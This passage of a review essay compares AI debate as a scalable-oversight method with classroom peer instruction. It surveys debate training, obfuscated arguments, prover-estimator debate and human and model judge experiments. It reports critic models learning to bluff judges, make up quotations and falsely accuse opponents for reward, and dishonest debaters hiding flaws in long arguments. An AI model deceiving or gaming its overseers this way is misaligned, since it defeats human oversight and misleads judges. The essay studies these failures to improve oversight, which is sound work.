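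In one version of the experiment, the researchers also told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but still rewarded him for winning. Early in training, he often conceded that Alice was right. Late in training, he rarely did, and he behaved just like a Bob instructed to attack. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem. With a weaker version of the judge, Bob made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him.

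For Alice, the same kind of reward encouraged correct answers. In some runs, the researchers told her to give a wrong final answer. At first she complied, but with training she began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and her peak accuracy was about as high as in runs without the instruction. This also happened when she trained without Bob, so the effect isn't specific to debate. Apparently, solving the problem correctly was the easiest way to satisfy the judge. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since ignoring an instruction is easier than unlearning a habit learned in earlier training.

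Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that without a limit on the length of his critiques, Bob learned to fool the judge and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limiting his critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented the collapse but may also have stopped him from explaining subtle errors. They think Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he responds, whereas she must write one that will survive any criticism. Allowing Alice a reply helped when the judge was very weak but made no difference with the normal judge. When Carro and colleagues had speakers take turns in debates, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second.

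Another test suggests that a speaker who can recognize the truth may struggle to convince a judge of it, even when nobody gains from hiding it. The researchers trained Bob separately with the correct answers, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite accurately. But when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent for him to learn from.

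It is also uncertain whether the opponent must be trained to win. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not learn during training was no better than no critic. But they cite a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, which used a different method and found that adding a critic improved accuracy while optimising the critic added little. If that is right, some of the benefit comes from having somebody criticise the answer, which a good classmate also does, and not from rewarding the critic for winning.

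#### Better answers from a misled judge

Brown-Cohen and Kenton would regard debate as working correctly even if Bob lied. They compare him to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whether or not it is true. They use only Alice's opening answer after training, so they judge Bob's criticism by whether it teaches her to give better opening answers.

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposed solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They think the problems were too easy for the starting model, which left it little to learn about mathematics.

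Solutions can improve even while the judge is being fooled, because training depends on how much more reward a right solution gets than a wrong one. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts only 40% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The advantage of a right solution falls only from 40 percentage points to 30, so the solver still has a good incentive to be right. But if 70% of the solutions are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 74% to 55%. The critic could therefore keep improving the solver's answers while the judge's verdicts were little more reliable than a coin toss.

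## When the speakers know far more than the listener

Bluffing works only on a judge who can't check what the critic says. According to premise 5, argument still helps such a listener, even when the speakers have far more information or skill. Peer instruction rarely tests this premise because classmates have done the same reading and heard the same lectures. They can usually follow each other's reasons and notice when a reason makes no sense.

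### Missing facts and weaker reasoning

A speaker may have facts that a listener lacks, or may be better at reasoning from the same facts. Suppose Ana has measured the hole in the plate before and after heating it, and Ben hasn't. Once he sees her measurements, he can answer the question as well as she can. Now suppose Ana is an engineer who says that the plate will crack if one corner heats up faster than the rest. The drawing in front of them gives Ben all the facts he needs, but he can't work out the stresses, and pointing at parts of the drawing won't change that.

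In peer instruction, every student can see the whole question, so they differ in their reasoning rather than in the facts available to them. The gap is small, since the student who is right may have only one idea that the neighbour lacks, such as the circle on the solid plate. Classroom results are therefore some evidence about small gaps in reasoning, but hardly any about large ones or about cases where the speakers can see facts that the listener can't.

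Debates about short stories mostly involve a gap in information between debaters and judge. Carro and colleagues argue that experiments should also cover gaps in logic, creativity and general knowledge, because future AI systems will probably exceed people in all four. They also point out that debating takes more than the ability to answer the question, since a debater assigned a false side has to argue consistently against what it knows and construct evidence for that side. A debater could be slightly better than the judge at answering questions and much better at arguing.

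### A flaw that neither debater can locate

An argument that an AI system can follow in a few steps may become very long once every step has to make sense to a person. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, it can be too long even for the AI to write out. In some forms of debate, the speakers therefore explore only one path through the argument. One speaker splits its claim into parts, the opponent challenges one part, and the first speaker splits that part further. They continue until they reach a statement the judge can check.

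Debate works if the opponent can tell which part of a false argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human speakers and judges, and found that a dishonest speaker could often prevent this by making what they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which of its many steps contains the flaw.

In one of their examples, a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that the claim is false. The dishonest debater splits the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges and says of each one that it contains no factor. Nine of these ten statements are true. If the number were 8,051, the opponent could try every candidate and find 83. But if it has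 many hundreds of digits, no publicly known method is fast enough, so the opponent has to guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits that range into ten smaller ones, and the opponent guesses again. After three rounds, the opponent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having reached a false statement. Otherwise, the judge checks a true statement and the dishonest debater wins.

The hope for debate was that a liar's opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. In this case an inconsistency exists, but neither debater knows where it is, and finding it is much harder than telling the lie.

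The judge can't side with an opponent merely for insisting that a long argument has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about one that is entirely correct. Almost every step in a flawed argument of this kind will also be right, so the judge would have to check a large part of the argument to tell whether it has a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime number example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, whereas a mistake in the proof behind the quick test would be much easier to spot. But Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including one about a ball on a string. To build one, the debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater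 argues for this claim by picking a still smaller one in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument is likely to contain several false claims, all of which sound reasonable.

The honest arguments were unwieldy too. One already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to favour the honest side.

This problem is likely to get worse as the knowledge gap grows. An expert may rely on concepts and experience that a layperson doesn't have, so an argument that a layperson can check may be nothing like the expert's own reasons. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% sure of many things but be unable to write such an argument for them in a reasonable time. Mazur's professor has a mild version of this problem, whereas a student's explanation of the heated plate is so short that a listener would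 soon find any flaw in it.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the opponent an easier job. One debater, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into a few smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then picks one, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn.

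In each round, the prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with its previous probability in the direction the prover named, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the new probabilities. The prover also earns a small reward at the start if the estimator rates the prover's answer as likely to be right.

In the prime number example, the estimator can say that the number is almost certainly not prime and that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing the factor. These estimates are consistent because exactly one range must contain it. Suppose the prover says that 10% is too high for one range, which the judge can check. Nine times out of ten, the prover is right and gains 10 points. Otherwise, it is wrong and loses 90. It gains nothing on average because it doesn't know where the factor is.

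An honest prover has to be able to win as well, and this requires two assumptions. One is that the prover knows the answer to every smaller claim that comes up. The other is that its argument is stable, so that small errors about the parts can't do much damage to the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ should be small. For example, suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least two of the eight are wrong. In the worst case, the eight studies form four pairs, and the studies in each pair are always wrong together. A 5% chance of error in each study then becomes a 20% chance of losing the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten steps that must all be right, the worst case is that only one step fails at a time. The 5% becomes 50%, and ρ is 10.

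If an honest prover relied on that ten-step proof, a dishonest estimator could give each step a 10% chance of being wrong. Together these estimates would be enough to reject the proof, but each would be only 10 percentage points from the truth, so the prover would gain little by exposing one. The protocol therefore tends to reject unstable arguments, including correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol still protects against unstable arguments that are false. They suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims with machine-checked proofs and use this kind of debate for claims that depend on many pieces of evidence.

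Their guarantee applies on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong debater on some of them. They prove that a good estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover, provided the prover splits each claim into a small number of parts. But their method of constructing it requires the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. In the July 2026 version, they also corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

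*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) leaves open how many real questions have stable arguments. Barnes replies that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples, because she and Christiano wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol rejects both.

In the same discussion, Irving explains that the debaters must have similar knowledge and ability, because a much stronger prover could find arguments that the estimator has no defence against. The protocol does allow both debaters to have far more knowledge and ability than the judge.

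Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to act as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, but the models didn't learn the roles. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover often split a claim into statements that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the theory, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, but their models were very small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A prover that can't write relevant subclaims isn't really following the protocol, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

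### Model judges with and without hidden facts

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both kinds of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using models that are now old. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated questions with two possible answers, and four models acted as judges. In some tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. In others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same material as the debaters.

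When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better after a debate than when answering alone. But all of them did best when they could just read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. The weakest judge and Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with debate than alone.

Debate generally beat consultancy, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Increasing the debate from one round to three had no significant effect. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or made them less accurate. The researchers suspect that weak judges who relied on their own reasoning ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

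The clearest gains in that study came from passing on facts, the part of debate that peer instruction resembles least. Newer experiments provide better evidence about gaps in reasoning.

### Five pairings of debaters and judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal hid nothing from the judge. The judge saw a problem and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles, each of which requires the solver to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid.

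One model, the proposer, wrote an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, decided whether to agree. Both then argued their case to a weaker judge. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. No model had to defend an assigned answer, so this was a fairer test.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. Suppose 70 out of 100 answers are right. A judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate but never catches a mistake. To calculate an F1 score for the verdict "wrong", one needs two shares. Precision (P) is the share of the answers called wrong that really are wrong, and recall (R) is the share of the wrong answers that the judge caught. Then

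F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

which is low if either share is low. The F1 score for "right" works the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge who approves everything scores 0.82 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge who approves 60 of the 70 right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, how many points of macro-F1 the judge gained from debate, and how often the judge did its own checking before a correct verdict.

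| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate | Judge checked, without and with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
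| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not, although the study could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the first pairing was 7.3 points, so the improvements range from about 7 to 16 points. They came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong answers. With Gemini, for example, wrong approvals fell from 18% of verdicts to 8%.

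The Gemini result is good evidence for premise 5. On its own, the judge could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet after a debate it judged about 92% of the answers correctly, up from 81% without a critic. The example grids probably helped, because a judge can test a proposed rule on them even if it couldn't have found the rule itself.

#### When the critic helped

A judge's gain depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic was better at this in the three successful pairings and about as good as the judge in the other two. The debaters' lead over the judge in solving problems doesn't explain which judges gained. That lead was larger in the last pairing than in the first, but the judge in the last pairing didn't benefit.

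The judges also used the criticism differently. In one programming task, the program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program treated totals of 3 and 4 as possible. Without a critic, the judge went through the examples in the problem and one trivial case, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the mistake, the judge worked through a new case and rejected the program.

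In another task, a gpt-oss critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge falsely claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and approved the program with 99% confidence. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows something useful and the judge treats the criticism as a claim to check.

The evidence for the first condition is stronger than for the second. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Careful checking may add little if the critic is no better than the judge, while a judge with a better critic could improve just by copying it. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within 3 points of their critics', which copying would also produce. The high rates of checking make pure copying unlikely, but a language model estimated these rates from the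 transcripts, and no human checked its reliability.

Telling the judge to check more carefully isn't a reliable remedy either. For the first pairing, the researchers originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and test the answer itself. When they removed those instructions, the judge's macro-F1 without a critic rose from 69 to 77. In one case under the original instructions, the judge invented a bug in a correct program and overruled both debaters, who had agreed that the program worked.

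The benefit also shrank when the judge improved. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the 14-point gain in the first pairing fell to about 3 points, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic but no better with one. However, a larger gap in strength isn't always better. Elasky and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) of four oversight games, including debate. Debate did best at a given gap, but oversight succeeded less often in every game as the gap grew.

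Rebuttals changed few verdicts and didn't measurably improve macro-F1. A single independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit, whereas a second consultant defending its own answer did not. The answers were short enough for the critic to find a specific mistake, so the experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments. The critic was also free to agree, so no one had to mislead the judge.

In all five pairings, the judge and debaters came from the same model family. Kenton and colleagues, who also used similar models in their debate training experiments, warn that people overseeing a far stronger AI system may fail in quite different ways.

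### Checking a neighbour's reasons

Both conditions that Elasky and colleagues describe also occur in classrooms. The Leiden medical students who had a wrong answer did no better with a partner who was also wrong than they did in silence, just as a judge gains nothing from a critic no better informed than the judge. Teachers reduce this problem by choosing questions that a good share of the class can already answer.

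In peer instruction, the students' task is to check a neighbour's reasons. The gpt-oss judge checked less once a critic had offered an opinion, much like students who let a better-informed partner decide. Classroom gains therefore come from a setting designed to encourage checking, which a debate judge may not do.

Elasky and colleagues sensibly recommend finding out beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. But measuring the critic's advantage requires questions with known answers, and people would most want to use debate on questions whose answers they don't know. An advantage measured on short programs might not extend to other tasks, such as designing a scientific experiment.

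A weak judge may find cooperating speakers easier to follow than competing ones. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and tried to reach a consensus that the judge could verify. With the weakest judge, this beat debate by 6.3% on average, but with two stronger judges it did worse than debate, by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from only one pair of speakers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The format is closer to peer instruction than debate is, but if both speakers agree on a mistake, neither will point it out to the judge.

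## Human judges who hear a debate

Most of those experiments used language models as judges, but the inference from the classroom is about people. If that inference is sound, people should answer more accurately after hearing a debate than they did before it, or than similar people who hear no debate. At least five studies since 2022 have tested this, with results ranging from no benefit to a rise of 28 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from differences in how much the judges could find out for themselves.

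### Stories the judge could skim

The two earliest of these studies found no benefit. Both gave judges one right and one wrong answer to questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 paid writers read the stories and argued for the answers the researchers assigned them. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with up to three short quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

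The judges were 194 online workers. Besides the arguments and quotations, they could look at the story, which was about 5,000 words long, but for only 90 seconds. Clicking a quotation took them to its place in the text. For comparison, the researchers gave judges the same 90 seconds with the quotations but no arguments, or with the story alone.

Judges were right 63% to 70% of the time with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. They were right 72% to 74% of the time with the quotations, and 68% to 72% with both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations came from writers defending opposite answers, so judges benefited from seeing evidence for both sides, but not from having somebody explain it. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they had ignored the arguments because they mistrusted them, and these judges were about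 as accurate as the rest.

The writers in that study had not responded to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also used fewer and better judges, the top 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot, and gave them five minutes with each story. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and the quotations, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% when they saw the rebuttals too. None of these differences was statistically significant. Judges could also abstain, which they did on 7% or 8% of questions, and the arguments still made no reliable difference when the researchers gave judges more reason to abstain if unsure.

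A judge with five minutes and a set of quotations can look up much of what they would have learned from an argument. These studies are therefore weak evidence about judges who can't check the source, and later researchers didn't let judges read the story.

### Stories the judge could not see

The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* saw only the parts of the story that the debaters chose to quote, at most about 2% of it per round. The participants were 19 people at New York University who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student. Before each debate, the judge estimated how likely each answer was. In 91% of debates these estimates were between 45% and 55%, so the judges usually started with practically no opinion.

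The judges also had a reason to avoid unnecessary rounds. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who was 80% sure of the right answer would gain from another round only if it made them at least 83% sure.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers added the consultancies about four months after the debates began, when the judges had more practice, which probably reduced debate's advantage. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped too early, after a single round or just after changing sides, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's final reasoning. When GPT-4 replaced the speakers, judges did no better with debate than with consultancy.

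Khan and colleagues found that human judges were more accurate when they read a debate between language models. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 judges through an annotation company and kept 21 after a training period. To avoid selecting people who happened to know the answers, they chose those who agreed with the other judges and explained their decisions well. Judges who read a debate were 88% accurate, compared with 78% for those who read a consultancy and 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. In an earlier study, people who could read the whole text were 89% accurate on similar questions.

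| Study | Judges | Access to the story | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 online workers | 90 seconds | 72–74% with quotations | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 freelancers | 5 minutes | 75% with quotations | 72% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | 19 debaters and researchers | None | 74% with a consultant | 84% |
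| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained annotators | None | 60% alone, 78% with a consultant | 88% |

The best-known result in favour of debate, the 28-point gap between 60% and 88%, doesn't measure the effect of argument alone, because the people who scored 60% saw no quotations. Quotations had already helped judges in the 2022 experiments. Neither study with a hidden story included judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so nobody knows how much of the 28 points quotations alone would have produced. Debate's 10-point lead over consultancy in both studies is a better estimate of what an opponent adds, although half the consultants were arguing for the wrong answer.

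These judges also differ from students in having hardly any opinion to give up, because they have never seen the story. A student who thinks that the hole in the plate shrinks has a reason for thinking so, and discussion has to overcome it. Two more recent studies used subjects on which people already had opinions, and the judges answered both before and after the debate.

### COVID-19 claims before and after a debate

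In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States to judge a set of 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream scientific views about the disease, and half were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each judge called a claim true or false, followed three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. The speakers were copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

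Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for sceptics and for judges with mainstream views. With consultancy, sceptics improved from 59.3% to 64.3%, while judges with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

The mainstream judges seem to have trusted the consultant too much, given that it was wrong half the time. When it argued against an answer they had got right, they gave that answer up 61% of the time, compared with 39% for the sceptics. When they and the consultant were both wrong, they found the right answer only 9% of the time, compared with 28% for the sceptics.

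Rahman and colleagues report that debate improved the accuracy of mainstream judges by 15.2 points. That is the difference between their final accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%), and about half of it arose because consultancy made judges less accurate. Comparing judges' accuracy before and after debate, as teachers do with peer instruction, gives a gain of 6.9 points.

The judges' Brier scores changed too. A Brier score is the average squared difference between how sure people say they are and whether they are right, so lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate. With consultancy it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so judges who had heard a consultant would have scored better by always saying 50%.

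All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably better than average, which may explain part of debate's lead over consultancy. These differences matter less for the change between a debate judge's two answers. But as in most classroom studies, no group answered twice with nothing in between, so some of the 6.9-point change may come from having longer to think.

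But the gain doesn't look like chance. The published percentages imply that 74 answers went from wrong to right in the debates and 43 went from right to wrong. Most of the first answers were right, so if judges had changed their minds at random, more of the changes would have been from right to wrong.

### Judges who began below chance

Carro and colleagues reported a larger gain in their 2026 experiments. They recruited people online and kept the answers of 507 (the groups in their detailed tables add up to 493). The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. For one question, judges had to decide what the United States did about commercial supersonic flight in the 1970s. The right answer is that it banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market, and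 the wrong answer is that it funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three rounds of up to 100 words each. Each judge read only one debate, so no judge could learn from earlier debates.

Among the 92 judges who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 judges who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves people's accuracy and consultancy does not.

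The debate judges' low initial accuracy makes that gain hard to interpret. With only two answers to choose from, accuracy would be expected to rise from 41.3% to 50% if all 92 judges had ignored the debate and tossed a coin the second time. That rise is more than half of the reported gain. The significance test (adjusted p = 0.028) compares how many people switched from wrong to right with how many switched from right to wrong. When most people start out wrong, random switching can also produce more switches from wrong to right.

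The debate group started low partly because the researchers wanted about half the judges to hold a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. But they aimed for the same balance in every group, and the other four groups began between 50.5% and 52.0%. The difference was largest among people with false general beliefs, only 20% of whom began with the right answer in the debate group, compared with 30% to 38% in the other groups. The debate group's first vote may have been low by chance, in which case some recovery was likely whatever the judges read.

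The 57.6% result, 53 right answers out of 92, is not reliably better than a coin toss. Coin tosses would give a result at least that far from half about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 67%.

The individual switches are more encouraging. Of the 54 judges who began wrong, 19 changed to the right answer, and 4 of the 38 who began right changed to the wrong one. If the 23 judges who switched had been a random selection, about 13 or 14 of them would have moved from wrong to right, and there would have been a less than 1% chance of 19 or more doing so. So the debates probably guided judges towards the truth, even though the final score doesn't establish it.

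Two other groups in the same study, with 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Up to that point, their task was the same as the first group's. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither change was significant alone. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people changing from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. A final score that high would be very unlikely if they were guessing (p is about 0.002, treating every judge as independent). Random answers would have raised accuracy by less than 2 points, because the combined starting point was already close to 50%.

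The study thus supports a gain of about 10 points rather than 16. This is close to the 7-point gain in the COVID-19 debates, which had different subjects and debaters.

#### A related question after the debate

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. After reading a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This is the closest any of these studies comes to using an isomorphic question. Accuracy was 50.6% on the debated question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterward.

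The result was not significant, with a confidence interval from 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, partly because these judges were about as accurate as those who answered the question they had heard debated. But the difference between the groups could be from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the comparison can't rule out a large loss. The two questions may also have differed in difficulty.

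Even a clear gain would be weaker evidence of understanding than the genetics students gave, because those students had to apply a concept. The researchers required each debater to argue consistently from a general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft exist. A judge who learned from the debate that airlines had flown Concorde could answer the question about the accident from that fact alone.

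### Switch rates in debates and classrooms

These two studies let us compare debates with classrooms while accounting for the different shares of people who began right. As before, a is the share of wrong answers that become right, and b is the share of right answers that become wrong. The last column gives (a − b)/2, the gain in percentage points if exactly half the people began right. The figures for debates and consultancies are calculated from the researchers' percentages.

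| Setting | a | b | Break-even | Gain from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouch and Mazur, physics class | 59% | 13% | 82% | 23 |
| Smith and colleagues, genetics class | 42% | 8% | 84% | 17 |
| Tullis and Goldstone, psychology classes | 28% | 5% | 85% | 12 |
| Porter and colleagues, hard architecture questions | 40% | 30% | 57% | 5 |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% | 75% | 15 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% | 60% | 7 |
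| Carro and colleagues, debate (92 judges) | 35% | 11% | 77% | 12 |
| Carro and colleagues, all three debate groups | 35% | 16% | 69% | 9 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% | 48% | −1 |

Judges who heard debates changed their answers at rates within the range found in classrooms. They corrected wrong answers more often than the psychology students but less often than Mazur's students. They gave up right answers somewhat more often than students in most courses, but about half as often as students did on hard architecture questions.

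The number of options makes the debates look slightly better than they should. A judge who abandons a wrong answer has only the right one left to choose, while a student with four options still has two wrong ones to avoid. If students and judges were equally willing to drop a wrong answer, *a* would therefore be higher in the debates.

Surprisingly, people did not correct their wrong answers more often with debate than with consultancy. In the COVID-19 study, they did so about equally often with either method (45% and 46%), and in the 2026 study, they did so slightly less often with debate (35% against 41%). But adding an opponent reduced how often people gave up a right answer, from 31% to 15% in one study and from 44% to 16% in the other.

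The consultancies in the COVID-19 study show why. Wrong judges switched to the right answer 75% of the time when the consultant argued for it, and right judges switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time when the consultant argued for that. In debates, these rates were 45% and 15%, so an opponent weakened both kinds of persuasion but weakened the harmful kind more. The ratio of helpful to harmful switching rates rose from about three to two to three to one. An opponent therefore seems to help mainly by preventing mistakes, which fits the hope that lies are easier to refute than to tell, at least when today's models argue about checkable facts.

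A break-even point of 69% to 77% also limits where debate can help. Judges who would already answer 80% of questions correctly could expect to do worse after hearing a debate, unless they were also harder to mislead. They probably would be to some extent, as students were on easy questions. In the COVID-19 study, the most confident judges, who had been at least 70% sure of their first answers, gave up only 13% of their correct answers after a debate.

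### Talking and voting after the debate

One group in the 2026 study also did something very similar to peer instruction. After reading the debate and answering again, 127 people discussed the question in online chat rooms for three to ten minutes, usually in groups of two to four. One of the researchers acted as a neutral coordinator and encouraged everyone to take part. The participants then answered a third time.

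The discussion barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Six people changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. If people had switched at the same rates as the psychology students, accuracy would have risen by about 7 points, which would probably have been detectable in a group of this size.

The most likely explanation is that the judges had little left to tell each other. In a classroom, a student who has understood the reading can supply a reason a neighbour hasn't thought of. These judges had all read the same debate on a subject they knew little about, so each had already seen the main arguments for both sides. The result doesn't show that discussion is useless to judges in general. A group that discussed the question without reading a debate would have been a closer test of peer instruction,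 but the researchers didn't include one.

In a separate group, 105 people each discussed the debate with two language models that defended opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this increase was not significant either.

Combining the judges' answers worked better than letting them talk to each other. Carro and colleagues assigned people who had read the same debate to 72 hypothetical groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest final accuracy for people in the study.

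Most of this improvement follows from arithmetic. If each of three people is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

which is above p when p is more than one half and below it when p is less. The people from whom the researchers formed these groups were right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% after it. The formula turns those figures into 48% and 63%. Voting thus exaggerated the judges' slight disadvantage at the start as well as their advantage at the end, and the gain of 19 points should not be read as twice the effect of debate on individuals.

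The benefit of weighting votes by confidence is also uncertain. After the debate, weighted votes gave the right answer in 47 groups and simple majorities in 45. Confidence may be informative, because judges who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that judges who were at least that sure were right in 94% of static debates. But confident people were often wrong on Koriat's misleading questions and in debates that researchers had manipulated.

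Regardless of these numbers, voting has one advantage over discussion, because judges who vote without talking can't persuade each other of the same mistake.

### Model judges and the pull of the majority

Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit for language models that judged the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Three other large models changed by 3 points or less. The study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, suggests that people are better at learning from a debate.

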